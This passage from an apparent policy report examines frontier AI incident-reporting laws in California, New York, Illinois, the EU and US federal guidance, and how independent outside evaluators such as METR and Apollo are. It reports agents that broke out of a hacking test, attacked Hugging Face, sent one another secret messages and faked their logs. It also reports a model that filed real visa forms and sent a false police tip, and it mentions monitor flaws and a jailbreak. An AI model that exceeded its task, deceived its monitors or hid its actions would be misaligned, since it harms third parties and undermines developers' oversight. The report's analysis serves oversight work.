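The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. SB 53 has no equivalent of the regulation that stops the FAA from using NASA's reports against pilots, so the Attorney General could use a report to sue the company that filed it.

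SB 53 does not explicitly let Cal OES demand a company's logs or interview its staff. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. A smaller frontier developer has the same duty to report but faces no penalty under the Act for failing to do so. The Institute for Law & AI finds it unclear what will happen after Cal OES receives a report.

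### Three days in New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, the 72-hour reporting deadline is one of the act's main differences from California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the required contents of a report, which are the same as in California. Reports go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. The office can write rules, so it may be able to require more detail than the statute does.

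Illinois also gives companies 72 hours to report. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the time starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. This makes it harder to put off the deadline by continuing to investigate. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law covers the same developers as California's and is the first state law to require independent audits of the largest ones.

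In Illinois, the company reports to both the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state Senate, exempts these reports from freedom of information requests. It lets only the Attorney General sue, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also charges large developers the cost of administering the law. That protects the agency from yearly budget decisions, though the companies under review will watch what it spends.

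A 72-hour deadline is useful when the danger is still present and other companies might be exposed to it. It is less useful for learning, because few companies will understand what went wrong within three days. California's law and the Illinois bill let a developer amend its first report but do not require it to, so regulators could be left with only an incomplete account. European aviation rules have the same 72-hour deadline, but airlines must then give the authorities an analysis.

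A company may eventually be able to satisfy New York, California and Illinois with one report. According to the law firm Davis Polk, New York's office can approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting. California and Illinois have similar provisions, and California's requires the federal standard to be at least roughly as strict as its own.

### The European Union

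The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act, sets the deadlines. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, but it still has a general duty under the Act to report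 serious incidents.

The AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its staff must keep trade secrets confidential. But the office also supervises the companies that report to it, so a company has the same reason to be careful about what it discloses as a hospital reporting to its inspectors.

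The EU's rules also have gaps. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the think tank GovAI, points out that the rules do not require an independent outside investigation or require developers to routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry. The AI Office may therefore learn a great deal from a final report without other developers learning anything.

### What Washington asks for

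On 16 October 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the National Security Agency (NSA) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents. The document uses the phrase "super intelligence" for AI because President Trump has told the government to do so.

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out two main definitions. In a control incident, one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator set to limit the task or keep humans in charge. A control near miss falls short of a control incident but makes one imminent or at least reasonably foreseeable.

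"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If a hacker hides instructions in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies do not treat the agent as the primary cause. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, thinks this is the right distinction, because a model that someone tricks fails differently from one that crosses a boundary by itself. He also notes that a control incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The state laws mostly require a report only after an injury.

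The hypothetical engineer's firewall problem would probably qualify as a control near miss, because an agent that should have been offline was connected to the internet for forty hours. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the guidance asks companies to share such events with the NSA and NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), preserve evidence, find root causes and tell the public where appropriate. But the guidance is written for organisations, so her manager would still decide whether to report anything.

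CAISSI is part of the Commerce Department and has no power to punish developers, which makes it the closest federal equivalent of NASA's role in aviation. But its independence is in some doubt, because in November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A company considering sharing an embarrassing near miss might worry about who else would read it.

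On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI. Within days, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had acted without instructions, the task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents and quickly remedy any harm. The Next Web's headline for Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, describes the task force as telling laboratories to report rogue behaviour. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, the task force's leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office.

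Congress has passed no general law on AI that would require companies to report failures, and the safety accord that company leaders signed at the White House is voluntary. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting in mid-October. The task force also put Michael in charge of designing a process for laboratories to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. Kupor suggested on television that independent auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to check compliance and pursue enforcement, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Unlike CAISSI, the task force includes the head of an agency that can take companies to court.

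MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans to update its main guide to incident response, with one part on attacks against AI systems and possibly another on misuse and malfunction. The update would give companies clearer categories for reporting incidents but would not require them to report any.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

KQED reported that OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test in July and broke into Hugging Face, which detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. OpenAI then disclosed its part in the attack, and it notified EU authorities.

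California received no mandatory report. At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the attack "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, quotes a spokesperson for the office as saying that SB 53 is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

Snow is clearly right about the first three triggers, since nobody died or was injured and the damage came nowhere near $1 billion. The fourth is a closer call. The agents sent one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring. This happened during an evaluation, but OpenAI had designed it to test hacking, not to elicit deception, so the attack would be reportable if it demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. About 700 agents joined an attack on an outside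 company that nobody had told them to carry out, so a reasonable official could have decided either way.

The developer first decides whether an incident must be reported, so the state may never hear about one that the company chooses not to report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. She has few ways to find out. Members of Congress have also demanded key records of the attack from OpenAI, with little success.

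The EU's rules may not cover every such event, even though OpenAI notified the EU of this one. The attack fits well into the category of serious cybersecurity breaches, which have a five-day reporting deadline. But OpenAI was still testing the models internally, and the Act mainly governs models that companies have put on the European market. GovAI wants reporting rules to include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

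### Anthropic's visa forms and police tip

In October, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent forms to the US State Department. According to Hoefer, the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form online and submitted that. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

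Another Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. Anthropic noticed 72 days later, in late September, and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay. Anthropic also made this case public.

The state laws did not require Anthropic to report either event, because nobody was hurt and neither model had deceived Anthropic in a way that demonstrated a catastrophic risk. Both would probably count as control incidents under the federal guidance, which came out about a week after the disclosures. The visa applications were little more than a nuisance. The tip could have done much more harm if officers had gone looking for a killer at a stranger's home. If somebody had been injured there, the tip might have counted as a reportable loss of control.

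Even then, California's 15 days would have started only when Anthropic discovered the incident, more than two months after the tip. The state deadlines limit how long a company can wait to report an incident it has discovered, but not how long it can take to discover one. Other developers have been slow too. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by the co-founder of a security firm, says that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach and that Google took about four months to confirm one in May. The author has a commercial interest in alarming companies about AI agents, but these dates are easy to check.

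Companies did not voluntarily disclose every case. According to Mission Local, Reuters revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

### How narrow should the trigger be?

One argument for a narrow reporting requirement is that a government office flooded with minor reports could miss the serious ones. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, stresses getting actionable information to the right people in time, but that doesn't settle how narrow the requirement should be. The Reason Foundation, a think tank that generally favours less regulation, defends SB 53's limits in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. It argues that AI researchers have no agreed standards for dangerous behaviour, so the law should first gather the information policymakers need to write better rules.

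The worry about volume has some merit, because a company running thousands of agents could have a near miss every hour. But the numbers so far are small. The TechRadar article counts about 30 disclosed cases of unauthorised actions by agents at four companies between July and October, and estimates the real number at more than 80. By comparison, NASA receives more than 10,000 aviation reports a month. The argument about gathering information also counts against the present threshold, since SB 53 produced no report on the year's best-known AI failure.

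OpenAI has changed its position on California's SB 53. In August 2025, before the law passed, OpenAI (2025) urged the state to ensure companies followed global and federal safety arrangements and to keep its economy competitive. A year later, after the Hugging Face attack, it asked the state to strengthen the law. Under its proposal, described in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, developers would have to monitor their models for serious incidents, defined as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

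That definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face. It would probably not cover the visa applications or the police tip, because Anthropic's models submitted information without taking anything confidential. It would also exclude any incident that stayed inside the company, even a severe loss of control. The duty to monitor is still an improvement, because companies can only report failures they notice.

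Critics think California wasted two years. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier written a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Wiener believes the bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Congressman Ro Khanna and Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing it, and Khanna wants a federal institute to regulate this kind of training.

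*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, takes a middle position on SB 53. It calls the law a critical first step that trusts companies to disclose evidence and has public bodies check it, but says California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One contributor has since joined Cal OES, another went to Anthropic, and an adviser moved to OpenAI, which shows how small this field is.

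A wider trigger would still miss failures by smaller models. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that thresholds based on computing power make little sense for agents, whose danger depends more on their autonomy, tools and where people use them. They cite researchers at the University of Toronto who showed in June that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm. Developers of such models often cannot see what users do with them, so a reporting duty on developers alone would not produce a report. Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover everyone from the developer to the company that deploys the agent.

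### What the lawsuit may do to candour

California sued over the break-in on 16 November, although it was too minor to report under SB 53. The lawsuit alleges that the break-in was a foreseeable result of OpenAI's inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

OpenAI disclosed its role, notified the EU and let outside investigators examine some of its records, and the state sued it anyway. Hoefer had warned two weeks earlier that a candid report of what failed and what the engineers knew would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. After the lawsuit, other developers' lawyers will probably advise them to publish less and let in fewer outsiders.

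But OpenAI could hardly have expected the incident to stay secret, because Hugging Face had already caught the intruders. The German website shows that journalists may find out what a company doesn't disclose. Anthropic made its October disclosures after California had subpoenaed OpenAI, so the investigation did not stop every competitor from disclosing. The lawsuit is less than three weeks old, so it is too early to tell whether it has changed what companies disclose.

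Aviation's reporting rules would not have protected OpenAI either. The FAA's waiver does not cover accidents, and NASA passes on accident reports with the names attached. An intrusion into another company's servers is closer to an accident than to a near miss, so suing over it is consistent with the aviation model. California departs from that model by offering no protection to a company whose agent nearly escaped. A pilot who flies too low and hits nothing can avoid a fine by filing a report with NASA, but a developer who reports a near miss to Cal OES has no promise that the Attorney General will not use the report.

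In November a White House task force urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. The task force cannot bind California's Attorney General or stop a victim from suing. Federal agencies would also need conditions like the FAA's, which exclude deliberate violations. Otherwise a company could knowingly run an unsafe test and then avoid regulatory liability by reporting it.

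By 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the California Legislature and the Governor its first anonymised summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If the office has applied the threshold to other failures as it did to the Hugging Face attack, it may have very few incidents to summarise.

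## How independent are the outsiders who investigate AI incidents?

The three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in did not work for OpenAI and took no fee from it. But OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, supplied the records they read and could remove any non-public information from their report. Other outside reviews of AI companies in 2026 had much the same weakness. Evaluators have mostly adopted sensible rules about money, but the companies still decide how much evaluators see and have a large say in what evaluators publish.

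### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. On 29 July the company agreed to let three outsiders study how the agents had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, a non-profit that assesses whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, worked under contract to METR. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes the terms they worked under in enough detail for readers to judge those terms.

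OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days and gave them about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. It had picked these by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps in their drafts, OpenAI invited them back for two days from 5 August and two more from 15 August. For the last visit, it ran a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board where agents had been talking to one another without permission. This search produced 1,196 transcripts.

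The investigators could partly check whether they had all the relevant transcripts. They picked 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they had the vast majority of the relevant activity. The NTSB had no such check on Boeing in the Flight 800 investigation, and its investigators learned of the company's fuel-tank study only years after the crash.

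Most of the transcripts were very long, often millions of tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). The three investigators could not read them in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, mainly running OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not charge them for this usage, which they estimate was worth about $400,000.

Their findings were unflattering to OpenAI. They reported that about 1,200 agents the company had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, that the attackers mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, and that the agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined it anyway.

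### What the company decided

The investigators agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such cases, including which models took part, what instructions they had and whether they tried to hide their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed. This was reasonable, since many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible. A yes would also shift some of the blame from the model to the test.

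METR had also proposed examining whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement left out all three. It also left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security compromise went, and whether the company's own inquiry and planned fixes were adequate.

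OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model first gained administrator access to a piece of its internal software on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened on 13 July. Hugging Face's account and the transcripts support the end date, but the investigators had no mandate to check the start date. OpenAI has disclosed that agents had used unapproved message boards during training since May and kept compromising OpenAI's systems after 13 July, but the investigators could not examine either activity.

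These limits on scope probably hurt readers more than the redactions did. A competitor trying to avoid the same accident would want to know why OpenAI was so slow to trace the attack to its own test, but that question was outside the investigators' remit. The NTSB runs crash investigations with help from the manufacturer, but OpenAI set the terms of this investigation, and the investigators took part at its invitation.

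The narrow remit did have some justification. OpenAI was still investigating, its staff were busy, and three people who initially had two days could not have assessed the whole company. They also listed what they had left out, so careful readers will not mistake the report for a verdict on OpenAI's safety.

### The investigation on the five tests

None of the three investigators worked for OpenAI, and METR took no payment, as its standard policy requires. Their free access to OpenAI's models is a smaller problem than its price suggests, because they disclosed it and could use it for little besides their analysis. But it gave OpenAI some control over the speed of the work. The company first capped the investigators' agents at 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the cap to 180 million and later 400 million at their request. A company that disliked where an inquiry was heading could have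 left the first cap in place.

The investigators were partly independent in gathering evidence. They could ask for more data, and often got it, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had made unavailable to its own researchers as well. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze transcripts, but it was one of the models whose agents had used the message board, and 122 of the transcripts in the larger set were its own. Wijk and colleagues report no sign that it protected its fellow agents. Its mistakes look ordinary, and they include missing some cases in which agents had altered their records, one of which the investigators found themselves. Still, an outsider would want a different developer's model to reread a sample, and OpenAI might well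 have refused to show raw transcripts to a competitor's model.

Greenblatt later wrote that the AI analysts' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported. The magazine concluded that the investigation was "not exactly a complete study". Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the investigators had made most of the same points in their own report. They wrote that AI agents had much worse judgement than human researchers and that spot-checking the agents' work was hard.

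OpenAI had considerable power over what METR could publish about its findings. It agreed at the start that METR could describe the scope and main terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The investigators' private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others, marking them as paraphrases. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions except where the text notes it.

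That statement is useful because METR would have found it awkward to sign if OpenAI had cut something that mattered. But it does not cover the changes the investigators made to structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and readers cannot see what the earlier drafts emphasised. Printing the company's comments with the report, as *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests, would at least have shown what OpenAI asked for.

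### The footnote

The best evidence on the fifth test, personal and career ties, comes from the investigators themselves. In a footnote they wrote that METR's work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies". They knew that a damaging report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. They wrote that these considerations affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stood by their conclusions.

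METR deserves credit for this admission, which few reviewers in any field make. But the footnote does not identify the judgement calls, so a reader cannot tell which sentences would have been harsher. Even without a friendship or a bribe, METR's independence is limited because it needs an invitation to investigate at OpenAI, whereas the NTSB can open its next investigation without Boeing's goodwill.

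While METR was investigating OpenAI's worst known incident, it was also the company's partner in a pilot that both organisations hoped would lead to more access. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes. The pilot's findings were unwelcome too, which is some evidence that the partnership did not make the evaluators timid.

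### Who pays the evaluators

METR is funded by donations, and its supporters include The Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and the British government's AI Security Institute. It has never accepted funding from AI companies, apart from free use of their models. It used to allow donations from individual employees of AI companies, except senior decision-makers, but now refuses any donation made or directed by an employee of a frontier company. Its conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in the report on each company.

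METR's ban on gifts from AI company employees excludes some of its most likely donors, because many people who care about AI safety and have money to give earned it at those companies. METR also has to match what the companies pay, since the researchers it wants could work there instead. It advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs".

Apollo Research, an evaluator that studies whether models deceive their developers, takes the opposite position on fees. Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market price, as clients in established auditing industries do. It refuses any payment that depends on the outcome, and any grant or investment outside the contract from an organisation it evaluates. It also takes staff off an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company.

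Apollo's rules prevent a company from paying for a favourable result, but they do not remove Apollo's interest in being hired again, which was the auditors' problem in Gujarat. METR's rules avoid this problem but leave it dependent on a fairly small group of donors, many of whom share its worries about AI. A company could fairly ask whether this gives METR an interest in alarming findings. That interest is weaker than the one a fee creates, because donors who want to know how dangerous AI is have no obvious use for an evaluator that exaggerates.

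### Careers in a small field

Neither policy does much about people moving among AI companies and the groups that investigate them. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Two of the three safety employees OpenAI fired in the autumn had earlier worked at evaluators, Tomek Korbak at the AI Security Institute and Mikita Balesni at Apollo. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation. Greenblatt, the only investigator from outside METR, now appears on METR's staff list.

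Joint research also ties outside investigators to AI developers. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo worked with OpenAI to stress-test training meant to stop models from scheming against their developers. It will now assess, among other things, whether OpenAI's training encourages scheming. Apollo's staff know the methods well from the earlier work, but they may also find it harder to conclude that training they helped test has failed.

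Evaluators can have embarrassing failures too. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in their own evaluations in which OpenAI's models acted beyond the test's intended boundaries. An evaluator that has just had such an accident may judge a developer's more leniently, or may understand it better.

The argument for tolerating these ties is that reviewers without them would be worse. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, writes that few outside organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely. It has an interest in saying so, since a shortage of reviewers makes less review look reasonable. But the Hugging Face case supports the point. The investigators got a much better set of transcripts because they understood how OpenAI had chosen the first one and could explain what was missing. A retired judge or an accountant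 would probably have accepted the original 285 transcripts.

It is much harder to tell whether ties of this kind soften findings, and the evidence is mostly anecdotal. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's work and marks which evaluations it did with a developer and which it did alone, as with the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen in June 2025. Comparing the tone of the two kinds would reveal little about this effect, because METR could study DeepSeek and Qwen without seeing any company's internal records, which is where the embarrassing facts would be.

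Confidentiality rules may limit independence as much as friendship does. METR tells its staff to base any comment on an AI company on public information only, and to avoid sweeping comparisons between companies, except in official communications. Companies would not share much with an evaluator whose staff gossiped, but the rules leave the outsiders who know the most about the companies among the least free to talk about them.

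### From approval to redaction

Publication terms have varied a good deal within one year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, assesses the risks of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and describes METR's agreements with the companies. They saw a draft a week before publication and could redact their own non-public information, but had no right to approve the public report. All four stayed in the exercise, but any of them could have left silently before approving the use of its information, and readers might then never have known that it had taken part.

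METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with companies influenced this design and made it slow to push back on redactions. For the same reason, it sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its assessment. Leaving out such a claim is ordinary editing, but METR's stated reason gives readers cause to wonder how it would treat one that was fairly solid and fairly relevant. One reader commented beneath the post that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

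The terms were worse a month later, when METR (2026) opened its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post. In the monitoring pilot that summer, the evaluators gave OpenAI a private 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. CNA reports that the evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it, though they expect more openness in future.

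| Work | Company's power over the public text | What evaluators could tell readers about cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment of four companies, May | Could redact or anonymise its own non-public information | That a cut mattered to the conclusions, if METR thought so |
| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, June | Review and approval of the whole post | That approval was required |
| Monitoring pilot, July to August | Could redact sensitive information from a summary | Nothing on their own authority |
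| Hugging Face investigation, August | Could redact any non-public information beyond the main terms | Whether important cuts remained unexplained |
| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, from November | Can request cuts of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How the cuts affect the conclusions |

Redactions can also remove most of the evidence for a published conclusion. In November METR published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) links the assessment to new concern about AI building more powerful AI. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative,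 saying it could help other developers go faster.

That reason is hard to dismiss, since someone who worries about the pace of AI should not want to publish a method for speeding it up. But readers then have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see, so METR's independence matters more. It is reassuring that METR also said Anthropic's own risk report from August had understated the acceleration, a criticism that an evaluator anxious to please Anthropic would not have published.

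### The promise of employee-level access

In September Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the access its employees have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this matters for incidents. Until recently, outsiders often tested a finished model shortly before its release. The Hugging Face attack involved models much earlier in development, so no test of a finished model could have caught it.

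OpenAI has reason to be cautious. Evaluators often work with several developers, as METR did in its May report, and CNA notes that companies fear an evaluator might pass secrets to a rival. In the monitoring pilot, OpenAI escorted the two researchers and let them use only its own devices, which never left the building.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols including conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and a process for resolving disputes. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, goes through the terms of each agreement.

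| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, and OpenAI approves which staff they may talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | One training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
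| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's agreement lets it set its own priorities within the chosen run, which is an improvement on seven questions settled in advance. Goodfire looks least like an independent reviewer. The newsletter cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion but Goodfire declined, and it compares Goodfire's role to contract work. Goodfire will be useful to OpenAI's engineers, but counting its work as oversight would be a mistake.

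None of the four firms will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies, which most people would expect an auditor to do. OpenAI says the agreements support its commitments under the safety accord that company leaders signed at the White House, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord asks for less than Altman promised, so that may well be true.

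Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. Korbak called the September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Balesni said outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access in the week he left, though Altman had already promised far more. Both men are in a dispute with OpenAI, which fired them, but Balesni was describing talks he had seen himself.

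OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, described the access as deep and aimed at the most important safety claims. Most critics do not dispute that four pilots are better than none, and nobody forced OpenAI to sign them.

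The terms on access to staff affect incident reporting most directly. If an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. Apollo may tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

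The invented researcher from the earlier example, whose director left nine failed runs out of a safety report, could not use these assessors as a confidential channel. They would be ideal judges of whether the runs were valid, and they would be in her building. But if OpenAI had not approved her, they would have to tell the company before discussing the matter. That could identify her, because only four people worked on the test. If she were on the approved list, she could talk to them, but they would still need the company to confirm her account or need to find the missing runs in records it had agreed to share.

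Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (September 2026) that such assessments may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Apollo then accepted a contract that gives it less than employee-level access, though it secured the right to explain the limits of its work publicly. METR made the same compromise. An evaluator that insisted on full access might have had no access during the winter.

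### Government evaluators

Britain and the United States have their own evaluators, the AI Security Institute in London and CAISSI at the Commerce Department. They do not need fees from AI companies and cannot lose a contract by annoying one. In employment and pay, they are more independent of the industry than METR or Apollo. However, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), written when the American centre was called CAISI, describes the company's access agreements with both as voluntary.

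The access that companies voluntarily give outside evaluators tends to be short. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the figures that companies and evaluators have published. The British institute received an early version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch. The non-profit SecureBio had eight days to test two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while METR had two weeks with an earlier OpenAI coding model. The British institute seems to have received little extra time for being a government body.

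The institute also tested the safeguards of GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around a model's refusals in general, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test the final version to check the fix. Transformer objected that the public therefore had only OpenAI's word. That is a little harsh given the outside testers, though OpenAI had chosen them.

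The two governments' evaluators also depend on their own politicians. CAISI is currently more exposed to political influence, since its officials have reportedly been asked for informal reports by a White House office. The British institute has its own ties to the non-profits, because it funds METR and works with it. If the institute and METR agreed about a company, that would not amount to two separate opinions.

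The European Union's AI Office has a stronger legal position because it does not need an invitation. But METR has a contract to advise it on assessing the risk of losing control of AI, so even the most powerful regulator buys some of its expertise from an evaluator that needs the companies' goodwill.

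## Do the AI industry's own information exchanges reach beyond the industry?

The AI industry's own information exchanges barely reach beyond the industry. It has one working exchange for safety information, run by the Frontier Model Forum, and only the Forum's six member companies have used it so far. Other companies have drafted a second, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a standards body that would write rules for reporting incidents. The only system open to everybody, FLARE-AI, comes from researchers and delivers reports to only a few recipients.

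| | Forum agreement | SAFE | FLARE-AI | Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In use since March 2025 | Draft, August 2026 | Demonstration, July 2026 | Planned for early 2027 at the latest |
| Who may send | Six member companies | Members | Anyone | Undecided |
| Who receives | The other members | The exchange and those affected | Whoever the reporter picks, if connected | Undecided |
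| Who governs | The companies' industry body | An alliance under the Linux Foundation, with governments as observers | The researchers who built it | Undecided |
| What the public learns | No individual cases | A preliminary report, subject to legal and security limits | Whatever a recipient publishes | Undecided |

A failure at Anthropic is a good test of these arrangements because it resembles the hypothetical engineer's near miss with the firewall but ended worse. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that on 31 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had attacked targets during evaluations that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. One attack reached the systems of a real cybersecurity company. Anthropic chose to publish this, but if it hadn't, outsiders would have needed some other way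 to find out.

### Six companies in private

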